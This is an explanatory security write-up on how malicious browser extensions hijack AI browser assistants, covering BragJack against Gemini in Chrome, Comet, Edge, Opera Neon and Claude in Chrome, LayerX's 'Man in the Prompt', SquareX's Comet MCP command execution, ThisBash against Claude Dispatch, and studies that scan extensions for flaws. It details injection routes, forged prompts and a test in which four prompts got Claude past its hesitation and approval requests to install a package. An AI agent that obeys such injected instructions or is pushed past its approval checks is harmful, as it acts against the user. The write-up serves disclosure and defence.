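The extension in Unit 42's attack used `declarativeNetRequest`, an API permission for changing the browser's network traffic. An extension with this permission gives Chrome a list of rules to apply whenever a page requests something. Each rule has a condition, such as an address pattern, and an action. The action can block the request, send it to another address, or change the headers, which are instructions sent with a request or response.

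Ad blockers depend on this function because it lets them use one rule to stop every page from loading anything from an advertising company's server. The design also protects privacy, because Chrome does the matching and the extension doesn't have to see the traffic. An extension can block requests with this permission alone, but to redirect them or change their headers, it also needs a host permission for the sites involved.

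An extension can use the rules to change what code a page runs, even though they contain no code themselves, unlike a content script. It can do this by interfering with the files that make up a web app, which the browser fetches separately, or with the headers that tell the browser which scripts it may run.

Chrome applied these rules to the Gemini app both in tabs and in the panel. Extensions are supposed to work this way in a tab. Unit 42 calls it trivial to inject code into Gemini there, and the extension gains control of only one website. In the panel, however, the injected code had access to files and devices that the extension itself couldn't reach.

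Unit 42 showed Google that an ordinary extension could use the panel to:

- turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user
- reach files and folders on the computer
- take screenshots of any tab showing a site with an encrypted (HTTPS) connection
- display a phishing page, which imitates something trustworthy to trick people into giving up passwords or other information

The user only had to click the Gemini button. Phishing in the panel is particularly dangerous because the panel is part of the browser, and people have good reason to trust it more than a web page.

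The attacker's code used the panel's functions directly, not through the AI agent, so this was not agent takeover. Training Gemini to refuse suspicious requests would not have helped, because the code didn't have to send Gemini any requests.

Unit 42 doesn't explain how Google fixed the flaw. The obvious fix is for Chrome to ignore extensions' rules for requests from the panel. Ad blockers would still work in ordinary tabs, and the assistant would lose no functionality. This flaw is easier to fix than ClaudeBleed was for Anthropic, because Chrome can distinguish its own panel from a tab.

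### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on five assistants. One attack exploited the Gemini flaw, which Weizman had described in March as GlicJack. The other four used the same idea against Comet, Microsoft Edge, Claude in Chrome and the AI browser Opera Neon.

According to The Hacker News, Forever Security describes each assistant as having a "brain" and a "body". The brain runs on the company's servers and decides what to do. The body is the part in the browser that can see the screen and take actions, and it accepts commands from only one trusted web page. Because an extension can't command the body directly, Weizman's extension inserted code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed permission to change web pages and the `declarativeNetRequest` permission.

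| Product | Route | Power gained | Vendor's response | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Code in `gemini.google.com` in the panel | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Confirmed the flaw and paid $7,000 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | CVE-2026-0628 |
| Comet | Code in `perplexity.ai` | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | Paid $7,000 | None reported | None |
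| Microsoft Edge | Code in the assistant's trusted page | Control of the agent | Rated the flaw moderate and paid $5,000 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2, 2026 | CVE-2026-55945 |
| Opera Neon | Code in the assistant's trusted page | Control of the agent | Paid $900 | None reported | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Code in the assistant's trusted page, presumably `claude.ai` | Control of the agent | Paid $600 | None reported | None |

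The payments are bug bounties, which companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws. Google and Microsoft have published records of the flaws in their products, but the findings about Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come only from Forever Security. The lack of an announced fix doesn't prove that those three products are still vulnerable, since companies can repair flaws without saying so.

Comet was the worst case because Perplexity built the whole browser around its agent. Weizman's extension could read any file on the computer. Zenity Labs had studied a version of Comet in which the agent refused to open local files, so Weizman may have tested a different version or reached the files without going through the agent.

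Some of the coverage blurred the differences between the products. The summary in *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) mentions file access and spying through the camera without saying which products each worked on. Only the Chrome attack reached the camera, and only the Chrome and Comet attacks reached files. The title also counts Claude in Chrome as one of the five browsers, although it isn't a browser.

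Reports also differ on whether the user had to click anything. The Hacker News mentions a single click, but Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing none. They may be counting differently, since the Gemini attack required the user to open the panel, which someone who uses Gemini would do anyway. A teaser for Loupia (2026), in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, describes an attack with neither a click nor malicious code. The claim about malicious code is wrong, because the extension is itself malicious code, and the user has to have installed it.

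The attack led to agent takeover in four of the products. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent summarized the user's emails and sent them out. Forever Security uses the term "prompt forcing" for controlling an agent's input channel so that the attacker's instructions arrive as the user's own. The term is clearer than "prompt injection", which other researchers had used for similar attacks on Claude.

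### The forerunner on ordinary chatbot pages

In 2025, LayerX, the company that later reported ClaudeBleed, showed that an extension could send prompts on a chatbot's website as if the user had typed them. It called the attack "Man in the Prompt". The box where people type to a chatbot is part of the web page, so an extension that can change the page can also write in the box and read the reply.

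LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a demonstration with ChatGPT. An outside server sent a question to a browser extension, which opened ChatGPT in a background tab and submitted the question. The extension then sent the answer to the attacker and deleted the chat, so the user would find nothing unusual in their history.

LayerX says the extension had "no permissions at all", which is true only in the same narrow sense as its similar claim about ClaudeBleed.

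The attacker in this demonstration could get only information that ChatGPT already had or could find. That might include sensitive material, especially at companies that have connected a chatbot to internal documents. The chatbot's page couldn't turn on a camera or click buttons in another tab, but browser assistants had the same weakness and could do both.

### Microsoft's rating of the Edge flaw

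Microsoft's record of the Edge attack describes a much milder attack than Forever Security does. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), another security company's summary of the record, gives a severity score of 4.2 out of 10. The US agency CISA gave the Chrome flaw 8.8.

Microsoft classifies the Edge flaw as information disclosure by an "authorized attacker", meaning someone who already has some access to the system. It attributes the flaw to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two overlapping operations finishes first. Attacks on such faults can be unreliable, and Microsoft rates the complexity of this attack as high. It expects only a small loss of confidentiality and few unauthorized changes.

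The last part of this rating is hard to reconcile with control of an agent. Forever Security reports that the extension couldn't take screenshots or read files through Edge, but could give the agent instructions. If the agent could open the user's email, as in the demonstration Trent describes, the loss of confidentiality could be serious. Rating both kinds of harm as high, with everything else unchanged, would raise the score from 4.2 to 7.5.

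Microsoft may have had good reasons for the lower rating, such as limits on what Edge's agent would do. The STAR Labs page lists no known exploitation and an estimated chance of about 0.15% that someone would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Still, a company that read only Microsoft's record would not learn that an outsider might be able to direct its employees' assistants. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55945 Microsoft Edge (Chromium-based) Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that customers must act to fix the flaw, so an administrator who judged it unimportant might leave it unfixed.

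### What a malicious extension can do anyway

All five BragJack attacks require a malicious extension already running in the victim's browser. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether such an attack reveals a flaw in the assistant. Unit 42 acknowledges that many people don't find extension attacks very interesting, because the attacker must first get the extension installed.

That view is reasonable, because a malicious ad blocker with access to every site can already read the user's email, copy their passwords and act in their accounts. Weizman accepts that this is "already a serious compromise". Such an extension can copy the user's emails, so it doesn't need an AI agent to summarize them.

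Some of the other powers aren't new either. Chrome lets an extension with access to all sites screenshot the visible tab. Extensions can also do something close to phishing in an assistant's panel, without exploiting a flaw in the assistant. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes extensions that display a copy of an assistant's sidebar. The copy usually passes on the real AI's answers, but in certain situations it shows a malicious link or instruction.

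On this view, an assistant's maker is in the same position as a bank. If a malicious extension changes a bank's payment page to send money to a thief, few people would call this a flaw in the bank's website. The bank can add checks to the page, but the extension can change those too. It would make more sense for browser makers to keep malicious extensions out of their stores, and for users to install fewer extensions.

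Some of the vendors' decisions fit this argument. Opera and Anthropic each paid less than $1,000, and neither finding received a CVE. Microsoft described the attacker as already authorized, which also lowered the flaw's severity score.

### What the user agreed to

The opposing argument is that the user agreed to much less. An extension's permissions are useful only if they limit what the extension can do. Someone who lets an extension change web pages might reasonably expect it to see their email, but not to turn on their camera. Chrome doesn't let extensions open files on the computer unless the user turns on a separate setting for each extension, and Unit 42's extension got around that limit through the Gemini panel.

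An extension that controls an assistant's page can get access to things unrelated to that page. This differs from the bank example, where the extension gets access to the bank account, which the user could have predicted from the warning.

Unit 42 judges an extension's influence over a page by which component loads the page. It expects an extension to be able to influence a website, but considers influence over part of the browser a serious security risk. Weizman applies similar reasoning to Claude Dispatch, a feature that let people send tasks from a website to an agent on their computer. He argues that permission to interact with a website shouldn't include permission to run commands on the computer. Anthropic acknowledged his report as valid, even though the attack needed a malicious extension.

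Google also treated its case as a flaw in the browser. It fixed the panel and paid a bounty rather than telling Unit 42 that users shouldn't install malicious extensions. Microsoft's score is low, but it includes a finding that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component to something under separate control, which is close to the researchers' argument.

Surprisingly, Perplexity paid more for an attack that needed a malicious extension ($7,000) than for Hacktron's attack, which needed only a click on a link ($6,000). The difference is too small to prove much, but Perplexity clearly didn't dismiss the first report because the attack needed an extension.

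The bounties don't reliably show which flaws were more serious, because companies have different budgets and pay scales. For flaws that gave an attacker control of the agent, Microsoft paid $5,000 for the one in Edge, while Anthropic paid $600.

### How malicious extensions reach users

The need for an extension offers limited reassurance, because people do install malicious ones. Kaspersky considers it "highly probable" that an unsuspecting user will install one, because dozens of malicious and suspicious extensions have passed the Chrome Web Store's checks. Unit 42 reports that the number of malicious extensions in web stores has grown in recent years. Stores often remove them quickly, but many people can install one before that happens.

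Attackers have exploited interest in AI by publishing fake assistants. *AiFrame* (Zargarov, February 2026) described a coordinated campaign of Chrome extensions that targeted 260,000 users with offers of help with chat, writing, summaries and Gmail. Tom's Guide's *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches* reports on another imitation. Genuine products make the fakes harder to spot. *Malicious GenAI Chrome extensions*, a 2025 conference presentation by Palo Alto Networks, reported hundreds of new AI extensions each week.

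Fake AI tools are especially worrying here because their users probably also have a real assistant, and a request for access to that assistant's website would not look suspicious.

Users can also end up with a malicious extension without installing anything new. Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and then send a malicious version to everyone who already had them. Checking an extension's reviews before installing it doesn't protect against this. LayerX reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension, and 53% have more than ten.

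These figures come from companies that sell protection against such threats, and none measures how often an extension attacks an assistant. The Hacker News describes all five BragJack attacks as demonstrations, with no known use by criminals. The real campaigns suggest that attackers can succeed without using an assistant. Cubbins (2026), in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords*, reports that more than 19 extensions for Chrome and Edge turned off security controls, injected code and stole saved logins.

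That campaign supports both arguments. It shows that a malicious extension is dangerous even in a browser with no AI, and that attackers already get extensions with the necessary access into people's browsers. They could therefore add an attack on an assistant without finding new victims.

### Comparing the extension's power before and after

The dispute is easier to settle one product at a time than in general. The answer depends on whether the extension can do more with the assistant than without it.

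In Gemini in Chrome and Comet, an extension could clearly use the assistant to gain access it didn't already have. Access to web pages doesn't normally include the user's files, so these were flaws in the products even if the extension could already access every site. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, what an extension gains depends on the access it already has, as it did with ClaudeBleed. An extension with access to every site gains mostly convenience, while one limited to the assistant's page gains far more.

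Attackers also have more reason to build an extension limited to the assistant's page. It requests access to fewer sites, so its installation warning is less alarming, and a company that blocks extensions with access to every site might still allow it. Vendors should therefore assess how well their assistants resist an extension with narrow permissions, rather than assume that the attacker already controls everything.

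Browser makers can do more about this than Anthropic. Chrome already prevents extensions from running scripts on the Chrome Web Store's own pages, because a malicious extension could otherwise use them to install more extensions. Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera could protect their assistants' trusted pages in the same way. Ad blockers and accessibility tools would then stop working on those pages, which might matter to some people who use the chatbot in an ordinary tab. The browser makers could avoid this by protecting only the copy of the page in the assistant's panel and refusing commands from any other copy.

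## From the browser to the computer: Comet's MCP interface and Claude Dispatch

The attacks on Gemini and Comet gave an extension access to the user's files. Browsers also try to stop web pages and extensions from starting programs on the computer, because a program can install a backdoor or encrypt every file its user owns. An extension that needs to work with a local program normally uses a controlled route called native messaging. Perplexity and Anthropic gave their agents other routes, and researchers used both to run programs.

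### Native messaging

A password manager's extension may need to get passwords from a desktop program. Three things have to happen before the two can exchange messages:

1. The user installs the desktop program, called the host. Mozilla's *WebExtensions/Native Messaging* explains that this happens through the operating system, with its usual security checks, and that the browser doesn't install or manage the host.
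2. The host's installer adds a small file for the browser to read. The file gives the host's location and lists the IDs of the extensions that may contact it.
3. The extension declares the `nativeMessaging` permission in its manifest.

The file in the second step is called a host manifest. Microsoft's *Native messaging* notes that it is separate from the extension's own manifest. text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020) gives the example of a host that files bug reports in a database on the user's computer. Its host manifest lists a single extension, so no other extension can use the host.

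Web pages can't contact a native messaging host directly. Content scripts can't either, according to Google's *Native messaging*, and have to go through another part of their extension, such as its service worker. But the browser checks only which extension is calling. If that extension forwards a web page's commands without checking them, it becomes a confused deputy, and the host can't distinguish those commands from the extension's own. This matters because the host runs with the user's rights, outside the browser's restrictions on pages and extensions.

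In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff describes finding a host manifest from Anthropic in the Brave browser's folder on a Mac in April 2026. The file allowed extensions with any of three IDs to start a helper program inside Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. Hanff had installed the app but never a Claude extension.

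On a second Mac, Hanff found identical files for seven browsers, only two of which, Chrome and Brave, were installed. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation, which suggests that the app would replace any file the user deleted. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, listed only Chrome and Edge as supported.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered at the time. Malwarebytes looked for a rebuttal and found none (*Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS*, 2026). In That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*, Hanff also reported no reply and demanded that Anthropic remove the files until a user chose to install the extension.

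"Spyware" is too strong a word, because Hanff acknowledges that the helper does nothing until one of the three extensions calls it, and doesn't report that it collected any data. Hanff also warns that an attacker who compromised one of those extensions could run code outside the browser, though whether they could depends on which commands the helper accepts. The complaint about consent is fairer. Someone who adds the extension months later may not realize that it can already start a program on their computer, and Anthropic could have avoided this by creating the file only when the user added the extension.

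### A command interface inside Comet

Perplexity built Comet a more direct route to local programs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the AI model with a set of functions, such as searching a company's documents. Some servers run on the internet and others on the user's computer. To use a local server, the AI application has to run a command that starts it.

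Comet's MCP interface included the browser function `chrome.perplexity.mcp.addStdioServer`. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, published in November 2025, it could run any command the caller chose, including one that started malware. Native messaging, by contrast, lets an extension start only programs whose makers have listed that extension.

The caller, Comet's hidden agent extension, accepted messages from Perplexity's subdomains, so a script on one of those subdomains could send it a request to run a program.

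SquareX demonstrated the danger as follows:

1. The researchers turned on developer mode, which lets a user sideload an extension, meaning install it from a file or folder instead of a store.
2. They sideloaded a malicious extension with the same ID as Comet's other hidden extension, which handled analytics. Comet then gave it the privileges of the built-in one.
3. The malicious extension inserted a script into a `perplexity.ai` page.
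4. The script sent a command to the agent extension, which used the MCP interface to start WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom.

The second step shows a limit of extension IDs. A browser can usually rely on them to tell extensions apart, but someone who can sideload an extension may be able to copy another extension's ID. A host manifest's list of permitted extensions could have the same weakness.

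### Perplexity's denial and SquareX's answer

Perplexity called the report "entirely false" in a statement to TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*). The company pointed out that a person in the video turned on developer mode and installed the malware by hand. In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity called the scenario "contrived" and said the only risk was that someone might persuade people to load malware themselves.

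SquareX replied that it had never claimed Comet installed the extension. It said it had used a fake extension to demonstrate the MCP interface without breaking into Perplexity, and that a real attacker would more likely use an XSS flaw or tamper with the victim's network traffic.

The companies also disagreed about consent. Perplexity said users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the exact command and confirm any further commands. SquareX's head of research, Nishant Sharma, told Help Net Security that the researchers had not set up a server or given any such consent. He said the attack worked on every Comet installation on Mac and Windows without extra configuration.

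Both accounts could be true. Perplexity may have put the confirmation in the settings page where users add a server, but not in the browser function that ran the commands. A script that called the function through the agent extension would then have bypassed the confirmation. The fix would be to put the confirmation in the function, so that it appears for every caller, and to show the user the full command.

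SquareX published its report on November 19, and Perplexity then released an update that disabled the interface. After the update, the demonstration produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity confirmed the change but said it had acted from an "abundance of caution", because the publicity would encourage people to try attacks of their own. That is a sensible reason to disable a feature, so the update doesn't prove that all of SquareX's claims were correct.

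(They couldn't agree on the bug report either. SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on November 4 and heard nothing. Perplexity said it had received a link to a Google document it couldn't open, and that SquareX never answered its request for access.)

SquareX showed that a script on a Perplexity page could start a program on the computer. Perplexity's point about developer mode is accurate, but it explains only how the researchers got their script onto the page, not why the browser ran the command. SquareX also says three outside researchers repeated the attack.

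SquareX inferred the more worrying part, that an attacker could do this without the user's help. The inference is reasonable, because three months earlier Hacktron AI had used an XSS flaw on a Perplexity subdomain to send commands to Comet's extension. But Hacktron's team had tried to run programs and failed, and SquareX didn't test this route. Nobody has publicly shown the whole attack, from a malicious link to a running program.

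SquareX sells browser security software, and launching ransomware made its video alarming, though any harmless program would have proved the same point. Still, it is unfair to call the work "fake security research", because the capability was real and users couldn't see it or turn it off.

### ThisBash: from a web page to Claude Desktop

Anthropic introduced Claude Dispatch in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Dispatch in Claude Cowork* describes it as a way to start a task from a phone and have Claude do it on the user's computer, with the user's files, browser and apps. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent on the computer, Claude Desktop, can also run commands.

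In November, Forever Security published ThisBash, an attack on Dispatch. Anthropic promoted Dispatch as a phone feature, but Weizman found that it also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on `claude.ai`. The website didn't show a link to Dispatch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

A task could travel like this:

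1. The user signed in to `claude.ai` in a browser with a malicious extension, which could run scripts on that site.
2. The extension's script opened Dispatch and submitted a task. The request came from the user's signed-in session, like any other request from the page.
3. Dispatch accepted the task as the user's and passed it to Claude Desktop on a computer signed in to the same account.
4. Claude Desktop carried out the task with its own access to that computer.

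The computer had to be awake, with Claude Desktop open and Dispatch turned on.

In Weizman's test, the extension sent four prompts that led Claude to install a software package, getting past Claude's initial hesitation and its requests for approval. The package then opened the Calculator app, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. The researchers say a real attacker could have used the same step to steal files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions.

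This was agent takeover, as in the attacks on Claude's Chrome extension, but the agent could do much more. The attack worked even if the user didn't have Claude's extension, and the malicious extension didn't have to exploit a browser flaw.

### From a home computer to a work laptop

Forever Security says the browser and Claude Desktop could be on different computers. For example, someone might use a personal Claude account at home and also sign in to it on a work laptop. A malicious extension in the home browser could then run commands on the laptop, which may hold source code and the keys to the company's cloud services. The company wouldn't find the extension by checking the laptop, because it is installed on the home computer.

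The researchers did not demonstrate this. Their test used one computer, and they report no real attacks. The claim is nevertheless believable, because Dispatch was designed to carry tasks from one device to another. They also say they have seen personal Claude accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at their customers' companies, though they don't say how many. (Forever Security sells protection for company computers, so it has an interest in this scenario.)

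Anthropic had warned users about the general risk in *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, which says that "instructions from your phone can trigger real actions on your computer" and advises them to pair only devices they own and trust. That advice is sensible but doesn't help much against ThisBash, because people can trust their home computer without knowing that one of its extensions is malicious.

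### What a signed-in session proves

A signed-in session usually depends on a cookie that the browser attaches to each request. The browser attaches the cookie whether the request comes from a user's click, the site's own code, or another extension's script.

As Weizman argues, a session is therefore good evidence of which account is in use but weak evidence of what the account's owner wants. With Dispatch, the session did not show who had written the task, just as the origin in ClaudeBleed identified the page but not the sender.

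The session was reasonable protection for an ordinary chatbot. An extension that forged a message could start an unwanted conversation and perhaps read old ones, but the harm was limited. Dispatch let the same session control a computer, so a forged message could do much more, yet Anthropic did not ask for better evidence that the user had sent it.

Other services often require more evidence before allowing a risky action. A bank might let a signed-in customer read their balance but require them to enter a code sent to their phone before they can pay someone new.

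Anthropic could have made Dispatch safer by accepting tasks only from the paired phone. The phone app could sign each task with a secret key stored on the phone, and Anthropic could reject any task without a valid signature. An extension in a desktop browser couldn't use that key. Most users probably wouldn't have noticed the change, since they had no link to Dispatch on the website.

If Anthropic wanted to keep web access, it could have asked the user to use their phone to confirm each web task, since the extension can't reach a confirmation there. It couldn't reach one in Claude Desktop either, but confirming there would be awkward for a feature meant for people who are away from their computer.

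### Whether Anthropic has retired Dispatch

As of December 5, 2026, Anthropic had announced the shutdown but not started it.

Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14. According to the researchers, Anthropic confirmed it five days later but treated their report as a duplicate because its own staff had already found the flaw. On October 13, Anthropic told them that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. It missed that deadline, and Weizman wrote on November 4 that the attack still worked. The help page at that time said that Dispatch was closed to new users and that some existing users could "keep using it for now".

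Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* that Anthropic emailed users on November 30 to say it would shut down Dispatch in stages from December 7. This came almost seven months after Forever Security's report.

According to *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026), each user will get seven days' notice, during which Dispatch will work as before. After that, they won't be able to send it messages or connect a new phone. Dispatch will disappear from Claude Desktop and the web, but old conversations will remain readable in the phone app. Anthropic's help article gives no calendar date, so it's unclear when the last accounts will lose access.

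To end the risk, Anthropic's service has to reject new Dispatch tasks, or Claude Desktop has to stop accepting them. Removing Dispatch from the menus is not enough, because Weizman's attack used it from a website that showed no link to it. The plan Januschewsky describes seems to stop new tasks in one of these ways.

Anthropic's guidance for users is about moving their work to other products, which the company acknowledges don't replace every function of Dispatch. The only public account of Anthropic's response to the security flaw comes from Forever Security. People who still have Dispatch can turn it off now without waiting for their notice. They can also sign out of personal Claude accounts on work computers.

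### Remote Control, Cowork and Projects

Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch won't solve the underlying problem, because an extension could carry out "the very same attack" through two other features, Cowork sessions and Claude Code's Remote Control. The write-up includes no test of either, though Forever Security plans a follow-up.

The claim is plausible for Remote Control, which lets a programmer direct a coding session on their computer from another device. A coding agent normally runs commands, so an attacker who could send it instructions might need little else. But Remote Control works with a session that is already running, so an attacker would probably have to wait for the user to start one.

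Cowork is harder to judge. *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported in July that people can now use it from a browser or phone, and that its tasks run in the cloud by default. A forged cloud task could still read or change data in services the user had connected to Claude, but it wouldn't run commands on the user's computer unless Cowork passed the work to the desktop app. Calling this "the very same attack" is therefore an exaggeration for tasks that stay in the cloud.

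Anthropic's new version of Projects may deserve more attention. Januschewsky recommends it as the replacement for people who used Dispatch with files on their computer, because it lets them work with local folders from a phone. Weizman doesn't discuss it, and whether an extension could misuse it depends on where Anthropic accepts tasks from and how it asks for approval.

### Why a browser check can't protect a shared account

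Both attacks began with a script on a trusted company's page and ended with a program running on a computer, but the steps in between need different fixes.

| | Comet's MCP interface | Claude Dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Perplexity page, built-in extension, browser function, local program | `claude.ai` page, user's account, Claude Desktop, local program |
| Computers involved | One | One in the test, possibly two |
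| Program started in the test | WannaCry | Calculator |
| Company's response | Disabled the interface in an update | Plans a staged shutdown from December 7, 2026 |
| Where a check could cover every command | The browser function | Anthropic's service or Claude Desktop |

Perplexity controlled the whole route in Comet, from its own website to the function that ran the command. It could keep other extensions off its pages, limit what its built-in extension accepted, or require confirmation before the function ran a command. It could also turn off the interface with a browser update, which it did.

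No browser maker could do the same for Dispatch. If Google stopped extensions from changing `claude.ai`, it would protect people using Chrome, but a malicious extension in another browser could still send tasks through the same account. So could someone who had stolen the session cookie, without using the user's browser. If the task is going to a different computer, the browser there never handles it, so no check in that browser would help.

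Checking extensions for access to local programs would not have revealed either danger, because neither attack relied on native messaging. The malicious extension would have needed only access to the company's website, not the `nativeMessaging` permission or an entry in any host manifest.

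## What large scans of extensions have found

Each of these attacks came from a close study of one well-known product, so they don't show how common such flaws are. Since 2019, academic researchers have tried to measure this by downloading most of an extension store and using software to search for exposed message handlers, which let an outsider use the extension's powers. The two largest scans confirmed such flaws in one to three of every thousand extensions. Both scans predate AI assistants, and their methods work less well on extensions that take instructions in plain language.

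### Handlers that contain a risky function

*EmPoWeb* (Somé, 2019) searched 78,315 extensions from the Chrome, Firefox and Opera stores for ones that let web pages use their privileges. It used static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it. The program found the functions that received messages from web pages, then every function those called. If a content script forwarded the message to the background script, the program continued there. It flagged any extension where this code contained a sensitive function, such as one that reads cookies, downloads a file or fetches data from another site.

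The program flagged 3,996 extensions. Somé read the code of each one, worked out which message would trigger the sensitive function, and tested the likely cases in a browser. Only 197 of the flagged extensions (5%) had a real flaw. Somé estimates that an expert needs about 15 minutes per extension, so checking the whole list would take about 1,000 hours.

Of the 197 extensions, 63 let a web page read data from other sites, and 19 let a page run its own code with some or all of the extension's privileges. One Chrome extension, eRail.in, had more than 400,000 users and would send all of a user's cookies to any page that requested them.

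Most of the 197 extensions accepted commands only from particular websites. Somé suspects that developers opened many of these channels on purpose, as Perplexity and Anthropic did for their assistants. But of the 48 Chrome extensions that fetched data for a page, 37 could fetch it from any site. An attacker who found an XSS flaw on a website that one of these 37 trusted could therefore have read the user's data on any other site.

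### Following a message to a sensitive function

Somé's program raised so many false alarms because it didn't check whether the sensitive function used anything from the message. Data-flow analysis does check this. Take a made-up handler that receives a message from a web page:

```
const address = message.url;
const response = await fetch(address);
reply(await response.text());
```

The handler takes an address from the message, fetches it using the extension's host permissions, and sends the result back to the page. A data-flow tool marks the message as something an attacker might control, then traces the data from `message.url` to `address` and from `address` to `fetch`. Since the result also returns to the sender, the tool reports a flaw.

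If the handler always fetched the same list of exchange rates from the developer's server, the code would still contain `fetch`, but nothing from the message would reach it. Somé's program would flag both versions, whereas a data-flow tool would flag only the dangerous one, in which data from the message reaches `fetch`. To fix the dangerous version, the developer can store a few permitted addresses in the extension and use the message to choose among them.

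*DoubleX* (Fass, Somé and colleagues, 2021) used data-flow analysis on Chrome extensions. The tool builds a graph of each extension that records the order in which statements can run, where each variable gets its value, and which handler receives each internal message. This graph lets the tool follow data from a web page through a content script to the background script. The tool also calculates values where it can, so it often recognizes a sensitive function that the developer has renamed.

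| | Somé | Fass and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions collected | May 2018 | March 2021 |
| Sample | 78,315 | 154,484 |
| Flagged | 3,996 | 278 |
| Confirmed by hand | 197 | 184 |
| Confirmed, as a share of flagged | 5% | 66% |
| Confirmed, as a share of the sample | 0.25% | 0.12% |

Fass and colleagues report 89% precision for their tool, meaning that 89% of the data flows it reported really existed. They could exploit only about two-thirds of the reported flows. In many of the others, the extension cleaned or checked the data first, or the attacker could control only part of an address.

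The later study in the last row counted flaws more narrowly, so its lower rate doesn't mean that extensions became safer. It left out flaws that only let a page store data in the extension, which affected 90 of Somé's 197 extensions, and it counted a fetching flaw only if the attacker could choose any address.

Some of the flaws resemble those in AI assistants. One extension with more than 200,000 users would fetch any address requested by a page on `naturalreaders.com` or its subdomains, much as Comet trusted every Perplexity subdomain. Another, with more than 10,000 users, accepted outside messages but had no `externally_connectable` setting in its manifest to limit which extensions could send them, so any other extension could make it download any file.

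The researchers also tested whether an attacker could get an extension that exploits such flaws into the Chrome Web Store. They uploaded one that claimed to customize the new-tab page but sent malicious messages to two vulnerable extensions. Google accepted it a day later. The researchers tried it only on themselves and then removed it. An extension like this needs no permissions or site access, whereas the one in LayerX's attack on Claude needed access to `claude.ai`.

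### Flaws that the tools miss

Fass and colleagues checked how much their tool missed by running it on 73 still-vulnerable extensions that Somé had reported. It found 151 of the 163 known flaws in them, or 93%. The true detection rate is probably lower, because the test included only flaws that Somé had found. The researchers acknowledge that they can't count flaws that both their tool and Somé's miss.

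Four of the 12 missed flaws were in code that used part of the message to look up a function in a table. This is a convenient way to write a handler that accepts many commands. Comet's `CALL_TOOL`, which ran tools by name, may have worked like this. *CoCo* (2023) introduced a tool that can analyze such lookups. The tool analyzes a program's possible behavior without running it, giving priority to code it hasn't yet covered. It found at least 43 exploitable flaws that earlier tools could not detect.

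In *Extending a Hand to Attackers*, Kim and Lee (2023) manually inspected the 20 most popular extensions for each browser they could collect from, extensions that came with several browsers, and some other password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. They found 59 flaws in 40 extensions, many of which had more than 10 million users.

These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Kim and Lee assumed a stronger attacker, one who has already used a browser bug to take over the renderer process that displays a malicious page. This attacker can send messages that appear to come from an extension's content script. In 2023, the attacker could also forge the sender's address that Chrome passed to the handler. A handler that is safe from an ordinary web page can therefore count as vulnerable in this study.

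Kim and Lee also report that 18,432 extensions, about 15% of their collection, ran a content script on every page and used messaging or extension storage. An extension can do both safely, so this is not a count of vulnerable extensions. The researchers couldn't check them all automatically, partly because developers compress their code and write it so that the functions it calls are determined only when it runs. An automated check would also have to account for what each extension was supposed to do. For example, a message asking for a password is normal on the login page it belongs to, but not elsewhere.

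Reported flaws often went unrepaired. Fass and colleagues reported 48 vulnerable extensions to their developers or to Google, and only five had been repaired by July 2021. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024) found that half of the extensions known to be vulnerable were still in the store and still vulnerable two years after disclosure. Perplexity, by contrast, patched Comet within a day of Hacktron AI's report.

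### When the dangerous data is a sentence

An AI assistant might have a handler that looks much like the earlier one:

```
const task = message.prompt;
const response = await fetch(MODEL_SERVER, { method: "POST", body: task });
carryOut(await response.json());
```

Here the extension always contacts the same server, which belongs to the assistant's maker, and the page supplies only a sentence. A tool that checks whether messages can control the address passed to `fetch` would find nothing wrong, even though the page could take over the agent.

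Data-flow analysis depends on a list of sensitive functions whose effects are known in advance, such as a function that downloads a file. The effect of the handler above depends on the sentence it receives. The same code might summarize an article or forward the user's mail, because the model chooses the actions later, on a server that the tool can't inspect. The extension does contain functions that click and type, but their instructions come from the company's own server, which there would normally be no reason to treat as an attacker.

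Researchers could add the model's input to the list of sensitive functions. The tool would then report any path from an outside message to a prompt, and it would probably have flagged the onboarding handler in Claude's extension. But browsers have no standard function for sending a prompt to a model, so someone would have to identify the one each company wrote for its product. The tool would also give the same warning whether an assistant can send email or only write summaries.

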